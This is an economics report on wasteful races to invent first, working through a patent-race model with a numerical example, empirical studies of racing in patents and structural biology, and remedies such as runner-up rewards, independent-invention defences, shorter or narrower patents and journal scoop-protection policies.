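# Policies to curb wasteful racing to invent first

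## How a race to invent first wastes resources, and what a policy can change

In an invention race, several firms or laboratories pursue the same invention, and the first to finish collects most or all of the reward. Such races usually arise from the patent system, which gives one applicant the sole right to make and sell an invention for a number of years. An inventor who finishes a little later may get nothing for the same work. *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?* (Thompson and Kuhn, 2017) begins with the best-known case. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed for a patent on the telephone on 14 February 1876. Bell received it, and most people who have heard of Gray know him for losing to Bell.

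Economists have built formal models of these contests since the late 1970s, and the early models gave reason to worry that rivals may spend more on being first than society gains from having the invention sooner. A firm that finishes a month ahead of its rivals can make a fortune, but everyone else gains very little, because they would have had the invention, such as the telephone, a month later anyway.

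Part of the waste is duplication. If three laboratories each pay for a programme that leads to the same molecule, society pays three times for one molecule. Haste also raises costs. A laboratory in a hurry starts the next experiment before it has the results of the last one, pays a premium for staff and equipment, and follows up leads it could have ruled out by waiting.

Some duplication happens because rivals can't see each other's work. Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020), in *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, counted how often patent examiners rejected claims in a later application because of an earlier patent. To measure the effect of earlier publication, they used a change in American law. From 29 November 2000, the patent office by default published new applications 18 months after filing, instead of keeping them secret until it granted the patent. Across three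 estimation methods, earlier publication cut duplicated claims by between 2.9% and 14.3%. The measure counts rejected claims, though, so it doesn't show how much research money was wasted.

Racing also does some good, and a policy that ignores this will do harm. A second laboratory often does not duplicate the first. IPdigIT, a blog on the economics of intellectual property, cites Suzanne Scotchmer's argument that races raise the chance of success when inventors have different ideas for solving a problem, and speed up invention when any approach would work given enough attempts. Extra contestants add new approaches if each team has an idea the others would have missed, but they mostly crowd into one line of work if any competent team would have had the same idea. Getting an invention earlier is also valuable, and a good part of that value usually goes to people outside the race, including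 customers, firms in other industries, and later inventors who build on the result.

### A model of the race

The standard way to weigh these effects comes from Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, who treated research spending as the purchase of a chance. A firm pays up front, the payment buys a certain chance per year of making the discovery, and the earliest discovery takes the prize. A simple version, with a payment to the losers added, has these parts:

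- There are n identical firms. Each picks a pace, a, which is its chance of success per year. A firm at pace 0.10 has roughly a one-in-ten chance each year, however long it has already been trying.
- Pace costs ka²/2, paid at the start. The constant k sets how expensive speed is, and the square means that doubling the pace quadruples the bill.
- The winner's prize, W, is what the first inventor earns from the invention. The runner-up payment, L, is what each firm that does not finish first earns once the invention exists. The prize gap, W − L, is the difference between winning and losing.
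- The social value, V, is what the invention is worth to everyone, the inventor included.
- Firms and society both discount the future at a rate r per year.

If all n firms run at pace a, their combined success rate is na per year, and the expected wait is 1/(na) years. Discounting at r = 10% a year has the same effect as a 10% yearly risk that the invention loses all its value before anyone reaches it. An invention worth V on arrival is therefore worth V × na/(r + na) today, where the fraction is the chance that discovery comes before that loss.

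Now take one firm that runs at pace b while its n − 1 rivals run at pace a. The same reasoning gives its expected profit:

[bW + (n − 1)aL] / [r + b + (n − 1)a] − kb²/2

What does this firm gain from a little more pace? Differentiate the first part with respect to b, and then set b equal to a, since identical firms end up making the same choice. The terms in b cancel in the numerator, which leaves:

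Firm's marginal gain from pace = [rW + (n − 1)a(W − L)] / (r + na)²

Society collects V whoever wins, so the same step applied to V × na/(r + na) gives something shorter:

Society's marginal gain from pace = rV / (r + na)²

Each firm speeds up until its marginal gain equals its marginal cost, ka. The pace is efficient when society's marginal gain equals ka.

The firm's formula has two pieces, and the remedies depend almost entirely on the difference between them. The piece with rW, the timing motive, is the part of a firm's gain from speed that comes from having the invention sooner. It depends on impatience and would vanish if r were zero. The piece with (n − 1)a(W − L), the contest motive, is the part that comes from taking the prize away from a rival. It equals the rivals' combined pace multiplied by the prize gap. Society's formula has no counterpart to the contest motive, because moving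 a prize from one firm to another leaves society no richer. If r were zero, every dollar a firm spent on extra speed would affect only who wins, and society would gain nothing from it.

But society's formula contains V where the timing motive has only W. A firm that considered only its own timing would normally be too slow, because it would ignore the benefits to everybody else. The contest motive speeds the firm up. Whether a race is too fast depends on which of these two effects is larger.

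Some numbers make this concrete. Take three firms (n = 3), a discount rate of 10% (r = 0.1), k = 937.5, a social value of 150, a winner's prize of 100 and nothing for the losers (L = 0), with all money in millions of dollars. Solving the two conditions gives:

| | Free racing | Efficient pace |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of each firm (a) | 0.145 | 0.10 |
| Expected wait for the invention | 2.3 years | 3.3 years |
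| Total research spending | 30 | 14 |
| Present value of the invention to society | 122 | 112.5 |
| Net gain to society | 92 | 98 |
| Expected profit of each firm | 17 | 20 |

Free racing brings the invention a year earlier. Getting it sooner is worth about 9.5 million to society but requires about 15.6 million in extra research, so society loses roughly 6 million. This loss is a modest share of the total, even though research spending doubles, because the benefit of having the invention earlier offsets much of the extra spending.

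Suppose one of the firms, already at the free-racing pace, raises it by another percentage point. This costs about 1.36 million. The firm gains about 0.35 million from having the invention sooner and about 1.01 million, three quarters of its total gain, from the improved chance of beating its rivals. Society as a whole gains about 0.52 million.

The race hurts the firms too. Each would expect 20 million instead of 17 million if all three kept to the efficient pace. But no firm will do so alone, because when all three run at 0.10, a small increase in pace earns a firm exactly twice what the increase costs.

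In this model, the waste comes from each firm working too fast, not from three firms working in parallel. A single laboratory would have to spend about 42 million to match the combined efficient pace of 0.30, against 14 million in total for three laboratories at 0.10 each, because speed within one laboratory gets expensive so quickly. The model assumes that each laboratory's luck is independent of the others'. Where all of them pursue the same idea in the same way, the second and third attempts add less than the model assumes, and the waste is larger. The model also leaves out damage from skipped tests or careless work, so it understates the waste wherever haste makes the invention worse.

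### How far the result depends on the assumptions

This literature is best known for Loury's finding that, with the number of firms fixed, each one invests more than is socially optimal. He also found that too many firms enter the race, at least when small research programmes are disproportionately unproductive, and that each firm invests less as the number of rivals grows, though the invention still comes sooner. In the example, increasing the number of firms from three to five slows each firm to a pace of about 0.123, but shortens the expected wait to 1.6 years and raises total spending to about 36 million.

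*Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changes one assumption in Loury's model. A firm now pays most of its research costs as it goes and stops paying when any firm wins, which is closer to how laboratories spend money. Under this assumption, each firm spends more as the number of rivals grows, the reverse of Loury's result, but firms still overinvest and too many still enter. The way costs arise therefore matters a good deal for predicting how a given firm will respond to a new rival, but much less for the basic conclusion that racing wastes resources.

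Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, argue more cautiously that competition in research raises the level of innovation, "possibly beyond the socially optimal level". They add that the market may produce research that is too fast and takes too few risks. The model above can't show whether firms take too few risks, because they choose only how fast to go, not which project to pursue. A policy that slows every firm down may leave them all on the same safe project.

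The most important assumption is that the loser gets nothing (L = 0). Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, showed that the case for overinvestment depends critically on it. In two examples, each with two firms and running costs, he compared the research effort each firm chooses on its own with the effort that would maximise their joint profit. When the loser gets nothing, each firm's effort is 0.167, about double the joint optimum of 0.085. When the loser can copy the winner immediately and for free, so that both earn the same, each firm's effort falls to 0.073, a little over half the new joint optimum of 0.129. The race becomes a waiting game in which each firm hopes the other will do the research. In his model, a firm's research hurts its rival when the loser's payoff is below the value of still being in the race, and helps the rival when the payoff is above it.

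The same problem arises in the three-firm example. If a policy removed the contest motive and left only the timing motive, each firm would work at a rate of about 0.085, and the expected wait would be 3.9 years, longer than the efficient 3.3. Some contest motive is useful because it makes up for the benefits the winner can't collect.

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole pointed out that in models of Loury's type, past research has no effect on a firm's present chance of success, so no firm can ever pull ahead. If past research does improve a firm's chances, a follower that sees no way to jump past the leader may give up, even when it is only slightly behind, and both firms' spending can then fall. These models therefore suit fields where anyone could make a breakthrough at any time, or where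 rivals can't see who is leading. They probably overstate the racing in fields where leads are visible and lasting.

### The test to run before acting

Both marginal gains have the same denominator, so comparing them is easy. Racing is excessive only if

rV < rW + (n − 1)a(W − L)

with a measured at the pace the firms actually run. In the example the left side is 15 and the right side is 10 + 29 = 39, so the race is too fast. Dividing through by r turns the test into a ceiling on the social value:

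V < W + (n − 1)(a/r)(W − L)

In this example, if the invention is worth more than about 390 million to society, three firms racing for a prize of 100 million are going too slowly, and any remedy that slows them further is a mistake.

Misjudging V can be expensive. Suppose a regulator believes that V is 150 and slows the three firms from 0.145 to 0.10. Society gains about 6 million if V is 150, but loses about 22 million if V is really 600, because the efficient pace is then about 0.17. V is also the hardest number to know, since most of the benefits go to people who haven't yet heard of the invention.

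A race is more likely to fail the test when there are more rivals, faster rivals or a wider prize gap, all of which raise the right-hand side. Low benefits to outsiders also make failure more likely, because they reduce the left. In some cases V is smaller than what the firms earn, and racing is then excessive almost regardless of the other numbers. One example is the patent fences that Doraszelski mentions, which are clusters of patents that a firm takes out around a core invention. They can block substitutes and improvements that others would have made. Another example is a product that mainly takes customers from an existing one without being much better.

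### How common races are, and what research is worth on average

For a long time there was almost no evidence on how often firms race, because the loser's effort leaves so little trace. Thompson and Kuhn found a way to detect races in American patent records. An application stays secret for 18 months after filing, so two firms can apply for the same invention without knowing about each other's application. When the examiner reaches the later application, he or she sends a letter rejecting the overlapping claims as not new and citing the earlier one. Thompson and Kuhn collected more than four million such letters and looked for rejections that linked two applications filed within 18 months of each other.

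On that definition, 10–11% of patents were in a race. The share was 15.7% in computing, 13% in communications, 10.1% in semiconductors and 4.9% in biotechnology. The paper offers tentative explanations for these differences. Computing patents may require smaller steps, which leads more firms to pursue the same inventions, and strong patents in biotechnology may deter firms that expect to lose.

The figure could be too low because the method misses races in which one side gave up early. It could also be too high because the method counts pairs of firms that didn't know they were competing, and a firm that doesn't know it has a rival has little or no motive to race. Marx (2019), in *Comments on Ganglmar/Reimers, Kuhn/Thompson*, thought 10–11% was a lot of twins. He asked how many claims an examiner had to reject before a pair counted, and suggested checking by hand for false positives where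 the overlap was small. Thompson and Kuhn partly answered this doubt by showing that paired patents are far more similar in wording than patents that only share a technical class. But even an accurate count of near-simultaneous inventions wouldn't show whether the firms overspent.

The same records give evidence about the prize gap. The losers still got a patent in 67% of cases, though with narrower coverage. The other 33% abandoned their application, compared with about 12% of the winners. Winning still mattered, since winners were 11% more likely than losers to do related follow-on research and did 14% more of it. But a typical loser gets something, so L = 0 is an extreme case. The value of L affects the test. If L were 50 in the example and everything else stayed the same, firms would run at about 0.115 and the ceiling on V would fall from 390 million to about 215 million.

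There is more evidence on V, and it weighs against slowing research in general. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) tried to separate two ways one firm's research affects another. Firms that work with similar technology learn from each other, which benefits society beyond what the researching firm earns. Firms that sell in the same markets take business from each other, which benefits one at the other's expense. The study measured closeness in technology by the fields in which firms patent, and closeness in the market by the industries in which they sell. To estimate causal effects, it used changes in federal and state tax incentives for research. The learning effect dominated, and the social return to research was at least twice the private return.

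Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the exercise with data on American listed firms up to 2015. They acknowledged that rivalry could have outweighed learning, in which case research would be an "arms race" and there would be too much of it. They estimated the social return at 58% and the private return at 14%, a ratio of about four. A firm's private return includes whatever it takes from its rivals, so this ratio corresponds roughly to the ratio between the two sides of the test. In the three-firm example, that ratio is 15 to 39, or about 0.4, so the example describes a race that is unusual compared with research as a whole.

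More recent work mostly agrees about the direction and disagrees about the size:

- Arqué-Castells and Spulber (2022), in *Measuring the Private and Social Returns to R&D*, counted technology that firms pass on voluntarily through the market as well as knowledge that leaks out. The gap between social and private returns shrinks when they do this, presumably because an inventor who sells technology gets paid for some of what earlier studies treated as a free benefit to others.
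- *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2022) works from the economy as a whole, which nets out business stealing and imitation automatically. Even on conservative assumptions the benefits come to many times the cost.
- Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026), a review of the evidence, finds that the social returns to research spending significantly exceed the private ones, mainly because of benefits that spill over to the rest of society.
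- Fieldhouse and Mertens, in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, find high returns to government-funded research outside defence, broadly in line with the estimates for private or total research.

Whether a race is excessive also depends on whose benefits count. De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, estimate that the worldwide return to American public research outside defence is about twice the return to the United States alone. Their calculation is rough and covers public money, but a similar gap could arise for private inventions. A government that counts only the benefits to its own citizens could then consider a race too fast even if it looks too slow once benefits to the rest of the world are included.

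All of these figures are averages, or close to averages. Even if the average ratio is four to one, many individual races could have a ratio below one, and none of these studies identifies those races. A policy that slowed research broadly would hold back valuable projects along with wasteful ones, and on this evidence the losses would outweigh the savings. The case for a remedy has to depend on the details of the particular race: how many firms are in it, how fast they are going, what the losers keep, and how much of the benefit reaches people outside it.

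### Which term each remedy changes

In free racing every firm settles where

ka = [rW + (n − 1)a(W − L)] / (r + na)²

and each remedy works by changing something in that line.

- Rewards for runners-up raise L, which narrows the prize gap and weakens the contest motive.
- A shorter patent lowers W. So does less patent breadth (how different a rival's product must be to escape the patent), which usually raises L too.
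- An independent-invention defence, a rule that someone who made the same invention without copying may use it despite the patent, raises L for firms that complete the work on their own and lowers W.
- A compulsory licence, a legal duty to let others use an invention for a set royalty, lowers W and raises L, by amounts that depend on the royalty.
- A tax on research raises k. A flat fee for entering the race reduces n.
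- A research joint venture, in which rivals do research together or share its results while still competing in the market, reduces n if the members work as one team and raises L if they pool what they find.
- A common pace rule, a limit on the speed of research that binds every competitor, caps a directly and leaves the motives as they were.
- A windfall clause, a promise made in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI, lowers W.
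- Gain sharing, any arrangement that passes part of the winner's gains to others, lowers W in every case. It raises L only when the recipients are rivals; when they are the public, L stays where it was.

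## Sharing the reward with runners-up

Paying the firms that come second and third narrows the prize gap, so each firm gains less by beating a rival. In the three-firm example, the winner earns 100 million and the other two earn nothing. Suppose instead that the same 100 million is split, with 62.5 million going to the winner and 18.75 million to each runner-up. The prize gap falls from 100 million to 43.75 million, each firm slows from a pace of 0.145 to the efficient 0.10, and total research spending falls from 30 million to 14 million. Each firm expects to earn about 20 million instead of 17 million.

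### How much to share

The right split makes the firm's marginal gain from pace equal to society's. Both have the same denominator, so the condition is

rW + (n − 1)a(W − L) = rV

with a at its efficient level. In the example this becomes 0.1W + 0.2(W − L) = 15, or W = 50 + (2/3)L.

Many pairs of payments satisfy this, including 50 for the winner and nothing for anyone else, so a regulator can slow the race by halving the prize, without any sharing. In Doraszelski's two-firm model, some pair of rewards always produces the efficient effort, and in his worked example a range of pairs does. The pairs differ in how much the firms earn. With payments of 50 and zero, each firm in the three-firm example expects about 8 million, and a firm with better projects elsewhere may stay out. With 62.5 and 18.75, each firm expects more than it would under free racing, so a fourth firm may join and bring back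 some of the waste.

If the total pot, P, is fixed, only one split works:

W = (rV + aP) / (r + na)

Here that is (15 + 10)/0.4 = 62.5, and the runners-up divide the rest.

Sharing too much of the reward leaves society worse off than sharing none. If each firm gets a third of the reward no matter who wins, the contest motive disappears and the pace drops to 0.053. The expected wait grows to 6.3 years, and society's net gain is 88 million, compared with 92 million under free racing.

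### The legal forms

Patent law doesn't divide a pot of money. It can share the reward only by letting more than one inventor use the invention, and there are several ways to do that:

- An independent-invention defence protects anyone who made the invention without copying.
- A prior user right lets a firm go on using an invention that it was already using when someone else applied for the patent.
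- A runner-up patent gives later inventors a share in the patent itself if they finish within a set time of the first.

In each case the runner-up can sell the product, which raises L, and the winner faces a competitor, which lowers W. The two changes don't cancel out, because competition also lowers the price. Suppose demand follows a straight line and each firm decides how much to produce. If a monopolist would earn 100 million, two sellers earn about 44 million each and three earn 25 million each, so the pot shrinks from 100 to 89 to 75. Buyers gain more than the sellers lose. The invention's total value rises from 150 million with one seller to 178 million with two and 187.5 million with three. (A monopolist facing straight-line demand leaves buyers half as much as it earns, so the example's W of 100 and V of 150 already fit this case.)

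Prior user rights are the form of reward-sharing that legislatures have adopted. When Shapiro reviewed the law in *Prior User Rights* (2005), the American right covered only business methods, and European law was far more generous. The America Invents Act of 2011 extended the American right to industrial processes generally, and to machines and materials used in commercial production. A firm claiming the right must have started commercial use in the United States at least a year before the patent's filing date or the inventor's public disclosure, whichever came first. Most European countries require only use, or serious preparations for use, before the filing date. The defence appears to have decided few reported American cases, although a firm can also use it to settle a dispute before trial.

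Neither version does much to reduce racing. A firm that finishes three months after the winner has filed gets nothing in America or in Europe. These rights mainly protect firms that made the invention earlier and kept it secret, so in a close race L stays near zero.

An independent-invention defence would reach many more firms. *Tabarrok Defending Independent Invention* (2012), a post on the anti-patent site C4SIF, reports a finding by the law professors Christopher Cotropia and Mark Lemley that in most patent lawsuits the plaintiff doesn't allege copying. Some defendants in those cases may still have learned from the patent, or started work after it appeared, so the finding doesn't show how many would qualify for the defence.

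### The case for letting runners-up in

La Manna, MacLeod and de Meza published *The Case for Permissive Patents* in 1989, and several later papers developed the idea. Maurer and Scotchmer (1998), in *The Independent-Invention Defense in Intellectual Property*, begin with the oddity that only patent law shuts out independent inventors. Someone who independently arrives at a rival's trade secret may use it, and someone who independently writes the same passage as another author doesn't infringe copyright.

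In their model, every firm that enters the race pays the same fixed research cost and succeeds. Firms keep entering until the expected profit no longer covers that cost. Suppose the cost is 10 million and a monopoly is worth 100 million. Under ordinary patent law, ten firms enter and together spend the entire value of the monopoly. With an independent-invention defence, all the entrants can sell the product, so each extra one lowers everyone's profit. If demand is linear, five firms enter and earn 11 million each. A sixth would cut that to 8 million, less than the cost of entering. Total research spending falls from 100 million to 50 million, and competition lowers the price buyers pay.

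The defence also matters when only one firm has done the research. An outsider can threaten to repeat the work, and the patent holder's best reply is to license a few firms in advance, so that competition leaves too little profit to justify the outsider's research. The patent holder gives up a lot of profit when research is cheap, because the threat is strong, but little when research is expensive. The reward therefore rises with the cost of inventing, which doesn't happen under an ordinary patent.

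The defence fails if repeating the invention is much cheaper than making it the first time, because the price then falls too low for the first inventor to recover its costs. Courts would also have to tell inventors from copyists. Maurer and Scotchmer point to the "clean rooms" of the software industry, where a firm isolates its engineers from a rival's work and keeps records to prove it. They concede that news of success can be a valuable hint, as it was with the atomic bomb, but think this is rare, because everyone usually knows the invention is possible and the hard part is avoiding approaches that don't work. Their more serious caveat is that their model treats research as a lump-sum cost and leaves out how long it takes, so they can't use it to tell whether the defence would make inventions arrive too late.

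Shapiro's argument for sharing holds even if the race isn't wasteful. He compares two ways of rewarding inventors, a monopoly and a market shared by two sellers. A monopoly price drives away some buyers who would have paid more than the product costs to make, and economists call the lost value deadweight loss. Under straight-line demand, a monopoly that earns $100 million causes $50 million of deadweight loss, or 50 cents per dollar of profit. Two competing sellers would together earn $89 million and cause $22 million of deadweight loss, or 25 cents per dollar. If sharing weakens the incentive to invent, the legislature can restore it with a longer patent and still leave society better off. Shapiro proves that this works whenever deadweight loss per dollar of profit is higher with one seller than with two.

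He also finds that sharing changes what firms work on. If co-inventors share the right to an invention, success is worth less to a firm when its rival succeeds too, so each firm moves towards approaches its rival isn't trying and towards harder problems with larger markets. Some sharing always helps in these versions of his model. Full sharing is certain to help if each of two sellers would earn a fraction of monopoly profit larger than the percentage by which a second seller raises social value. In the example, those figures are 44% and 19%. The condition fails when two sellers would undercut each other until neither made a profit, since firms would then go too far to avoid a shared discovery.

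Perhaps his best point is that a rule can use independent invention as evidence of how hard an invention was, and cut the reward only in those cases. A patent office knows very little about this difficulty, so it gives easy and difficult inventions the same protection. But if two firms arrive at the same thing independently, it was probably easy relative to what it earns, and the patent was probably too generous.

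The main drawback Shapiro sees is secrecy, because a firm that can keep using its invention even if others patent it has less reason to publish it in a patent application. The study of earlier publication in the previous section suggests that this matters, since rivals duplicate less when they can read each other's applications.

*Runner-up Patents* (Henry, 2010) added a time limit, so that later inventors share the patent only if they finish within a certain period after the first. Sharing may weaken the incentive to do research, but the paper proves that under very general conditions the benefits of competition outweigh this loss. Policymakers could then adjust the length of the window as well as the length and breadth of the patent.

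### The waiting game

In the main reply, *On the Winner-Take-All Principle in Innovation Races*, Denicolò and Franzoni (2010) make two objections to sharing the market with later inventors. The race may become a waiting game, as in Doraszelski's example of free copying, and firms may spend money inventing something that already exists. In a model that includes both effects, they find that giving the winner the whole market is better than sharing it in a broad set of circumstances, especially in highly innovative industries.

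The disagreement is mostly about when the runner-up spends its money. In Maurer and Scotchmer's model, firms spend before anyone knows the outcome, and Shapiro treats the two discoveries as simultaneous, so no firm in either model can watch a rival succeed and then decide whether to continue. Denicolò and Franzoni consider inventors who finish after the winner. Letting such a runner-up into the market lowers the price, and it costs society very little if the runner-up had nearly finished when the winner announced. If it had barely started, society pays for the whole research programme a second time to get a second seller.

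Two other assumptions matter. If a second inventor can arrive at the same invention cheaply by studying the first one's product, waiting becomes more profitable and the first inventor recovers less. If outsiders gain much more from an invention than the winner does, the race may already be too slow, and then weakening the winner's incentive does harm even without any duplication. This may partly explain why winner-take-all does so well in highly innovative industries.

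I think a time limit answers much of the objection. Waiting is attractive only if a firm has time to catch up afterwards, and it can't finish a five-year programme in a six-month window.

Vermont (2006), in *Independent Invention as a Defense to Patent Infringement*, proposes a similar limit, under which the defence would cover only people who finish the invention before they have actual or presumed notice that someone else has already made it.

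### Who counts as a runner-up

The split of 62.5 million and 18.75 million pays every firm in the race, whether or not it ever finishes, so firms can profit by enrolling and doing nothing. If every loser gets 18.75 million, a fourth firm that never hires a scientist can expect about 14 million in present value. If the losers divide a fixed 37.5 million instead, idle entrants dilute the payment until the genuine runners-up get almost nothing. The three real firms then speed up to about 0.113, and most of the 37.5 million goes to firms that did no research.

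One remedy is to pay only firms that finish, but this gives runners-up a reason to keep spending. Suppose the winner still gets 62.5 million, and each runner-up gets 37.5 million when it completes the invention. At a pace of 0.10, each runner-up's payment is worth 18.75 million when the winner finishes, the same as before. But a faster firm now collects this payment sooner, so all three firms speed up to about 0.123, which undoes roughly half of the slowdown.

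An independent-invention defence has the same weakness, because it rewards only runners-up who finish. The table shows its effect in the example, first with an 18-month limit and then with no limit. American patent applications usually become public after 18 months, so this would be the limit if publication counts as notice. The figures assume straight-line demand, a patent that lasts as long as the invention has any value, and runners-up who continue at the same pace after the first discovery. The payments are averages that take into account the chance of finishing.

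| | Winner's prize | Runner-up payment | Pace | Expected wait (years) | Research spending | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free racing | 100 | 0 | 0.145 | 2.3 | 30 | 92 |
| Fixed split, paid to all three | 62.5 | 18.75 | 0.10 | 3.3 | 14 | 98 |
| Defence, 18-month limit | 82 | 7 | 0.14 | 2.4 | 28 | 101 |
| Defence, no limit | 54 | 17 | 0.115 | 2.9 | 19 | 116 |

The 18-month defence hardly slows the race. Society gains about 9 million from it, but only about 1 million of that comes from less racing. The rest comes from lower prices when a second firm finishes in time.

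The unlimited defence performs best in this model, but the model overstates its advantage by assuming that firms pay for all their research at the start, so runners-up can finish at no further cost. If firms pay as they go, every month of work after the first discovery adds expense, which is the duplication that Denicolò and Franzoni object to. A short window limits both the extra expense and the benefit.

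Structural biologists once used another way to decide who deserves protection. To work out the shape of a protein, they must first grow it into a crystal, which is slow and depends heavily on luck, and then build a model from X-ray data, which is more predictable. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, describe a custom under which other laboratories left a protein alone once a team had announced crystals of it. Several teams could compete during the uncertain work of growing the crystal, and the one that succeeded could then build its model carefully. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer.

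### When several prizes increase effort

In the example, splitting a fixed pot more equally always slows the firms down. Contest theory, the study of how competitors respond to prizes for rank, shows that this isn't true in general.

Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, study competitors whose results depend on effort plus luck. Extra effort helps a competitor only if it changes their rank. When luck rarely produces extreme results, the best performers finish close together, so a little more effort often decides who comes first, and a single prize produces the most effort. When extreme results are fairly common (luck has "heavy tails"), the leader is often too far ahead for anyone else's effort to change who wins, so prizes for lower ranks motivate people more. In the most extreme cases, effort is highest when everyone except the last competitor gets a prize.

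This result implies that sharing the reward reduces racing when luck is light-tailed but can increase it when luck is heavy-tailed. The race model in this report has light-tailed luck. The logarithms of its finishing times follow a Gumbel distribution, which Drugov and Ryvkin give as an example of a light tail. Sharing might have a different effect in a field where one team occasionally leaps years ahead of everyone else.

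*Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2023) studies contests in which competitors also choose how much risk to take. Each one picks an effort level and then adds any gamble that leaves the average result unchanged. A single prize produces at least as much effort as any other scheme. But if each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, as in the three-firm example, more unequal prizes lead competitors to gamble more without changing how hard they work. The paper contrasts this with earlier work by Fang, Noe and Strack on contests without luck, where more unequal prizes reduce effort under the same kind of costs.

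Paying only the winner can encourage too much risk-taking. *Competitive Problem Solving and the Optimal Prize Schemes* (Suzuki, 2010) models two people who each choose between a reliable method and a risky one that might be very quick or very slow. When only the first to finish gets paid, someone who expects to be slower with the reliable method has little reason to use it. On difficult problems, people then choose the risky method too often, which can delay the solution. A suitable second prize corrects this. Sharing the reward can therefore speed up an invention when the main decision is which method to use, though it can delay one when the main decision is how much to spend.

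Laboratory evidence is more about risk and care than total effort. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Ke and colleagues (2021) in which more unequal prizes made results more dispersed, as the theory predicts. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019), people played a simplified version of research, and those who competed to be first gathered less information before answering. Neither result settles whether a second prize would make firms spend less.

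### What racing does to scientific work

The best field evidence comes from science, where the prize is credit for publishing first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where structural biologists deposit their protein models. The archive scores how well each model fits the experimental data, so the measure of quality doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the topic. Hill and Stein used facts known before each project began to predict how many citations the protein would attract, and called this prediction its potential.

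Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Scientists finished work on the high-potential proteins more than two months faster, but its quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Structures of important proteins might be lower quality because those proteins are harder to solve. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at government-funded structural-genomics groups, whose job is to fill gaps in the archive of protein structures. These groups publish about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for other scientists. The quality of their structures fell less steeply as a protein's potential rose, as expected if competition were the cause. The comparison isn't perfect, since the groups also differ in their funding and mission. In a separate survey experiment, researchers who were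 told that a project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, but usually by starting again with a new crystal. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at about $120,000 per structure, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion using a wider range of costs per structure. Improved versions took an average of 3.1 years to appear. The race model does not include any of these losses. Hill and Stein still decline to recommend less competition overall, because competition may also make scientists work harder and attract better people.

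### How much the runner-up loses

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the same archive to measure the gap in rewards between winners and runners-up. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which two teams had each deposited the same structure before the other's became public. Both teams had already done the work, so the difference in their rewards comes mostly from the order of publication.

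The losing paper was only 2.6% less likely to be published. It received 21% fewer citations than the winner, or about 44% of the pair's total. Losing also reduced citations to scientists' later work, by 34% for beginners and 16% for experienced scientists. The winner's share of citations depended on reputation, at 65% when a well-known laboratory beat an obscure one but only 46% when the obscure laboratory won.

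Scientists believe losing is much worse than this. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 scientists, who on average expected to lose 59% of their citations if they were scooped. They also put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, while the data suggest it is about 3%. People decide how hard to race based on what they expect. If firms in the three-firm example believed that a runner-up got 41% of the winner's 100 million, they would run at about 0.12. If they knew it got 79%, they would run at just under 0.10. Publishing the real figures might therefore slow a race about as much as a generous change in the rules, and it would cost almost nothing.

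Journals have also tried to change the rules. Most of the citation penalty comes from where the losing paper appears, and among papers in the same journal it shrinks to 4%. Accepting scooped papers therefore addresses the largest source of the penalty. *Beyond scoops to best practices* (Marder, 2017) explains that eLife doesn't penalise a manuscript because a similar paper came out a few weeks or months earlier, and PLOS Biology (2018) made a formal policy of considering such manuscripts. According to PLOS's *The importance of being second*, six of the publisher's selective journals now waive their novelty requirement for work submitted within six months of a similar study.

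Other journals start the protection period at different points. Nature Communications' *Strength in numbers* (2020) commits the journal to ignoring rival papers that appear while a manuscript is under review or revision. EMBO's *New policies on preprints and extended scooping protection* describes a rule, shared by 17 journals, that protects authors for four months after they first post their paper publicly. This rule also gives authors a reason to disclose their work early, whereas Shapiro worried that rights for runners-up would encourage secrecy.

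Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021), in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, simulated scientists who copy successful research habits. Rewards for being first led to smaller and less reliable studies, and larger rewards for second place reduced the damage. This supports the logic of scoop protection, but only in a simulation. The races Hill and Stein studied end in 2017, before most of these policies took effect, so their figures describe the penalty that the journals set out to reduce but can't show whether scientists have slowed down since.

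## Changing the breadth, length and timing of the patent

A government can also slow a race by giving the winner less. A patent's value depends on how much the invention earns each year and how long the patent lasts. Patent breadth mainly affects the yearly earnings, because a broad patent keeps close substitutes off the market. If the invention earns π a year for T years, and nothing once the patent expires, then

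W = (π/r)(1 − e^(−rT))

where the second bracket is the share of an endless patent's value that falls within the first T years. In the three-firm example, an endless patent that earns 10 million a year gives W = 100. Discounting makes the later years worth little, so a 20-year patent on the same invention is already worth 86 million. To reach the W of 50 that gives the efficient pace when losers get nothing, the government could cut the term to about seven years, or keep the patent endless and narrow it until it earns 5 million a year.

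Both methods weaken the timing motive and the contest motive in the same proportion. At the free-racing pace, halving W lowers the timing motive from 10 to 5 and the contest motive from 29 to 14.5. It would be better for society to reduce only the contest motive. Narrowing the patent hurts the firms less if the losers can sell their own versions of the product. If each loser earns 15 million this way, the winner's prize needs to fall only to 60 million, and each firm expects about 18 million instead of 8 million.

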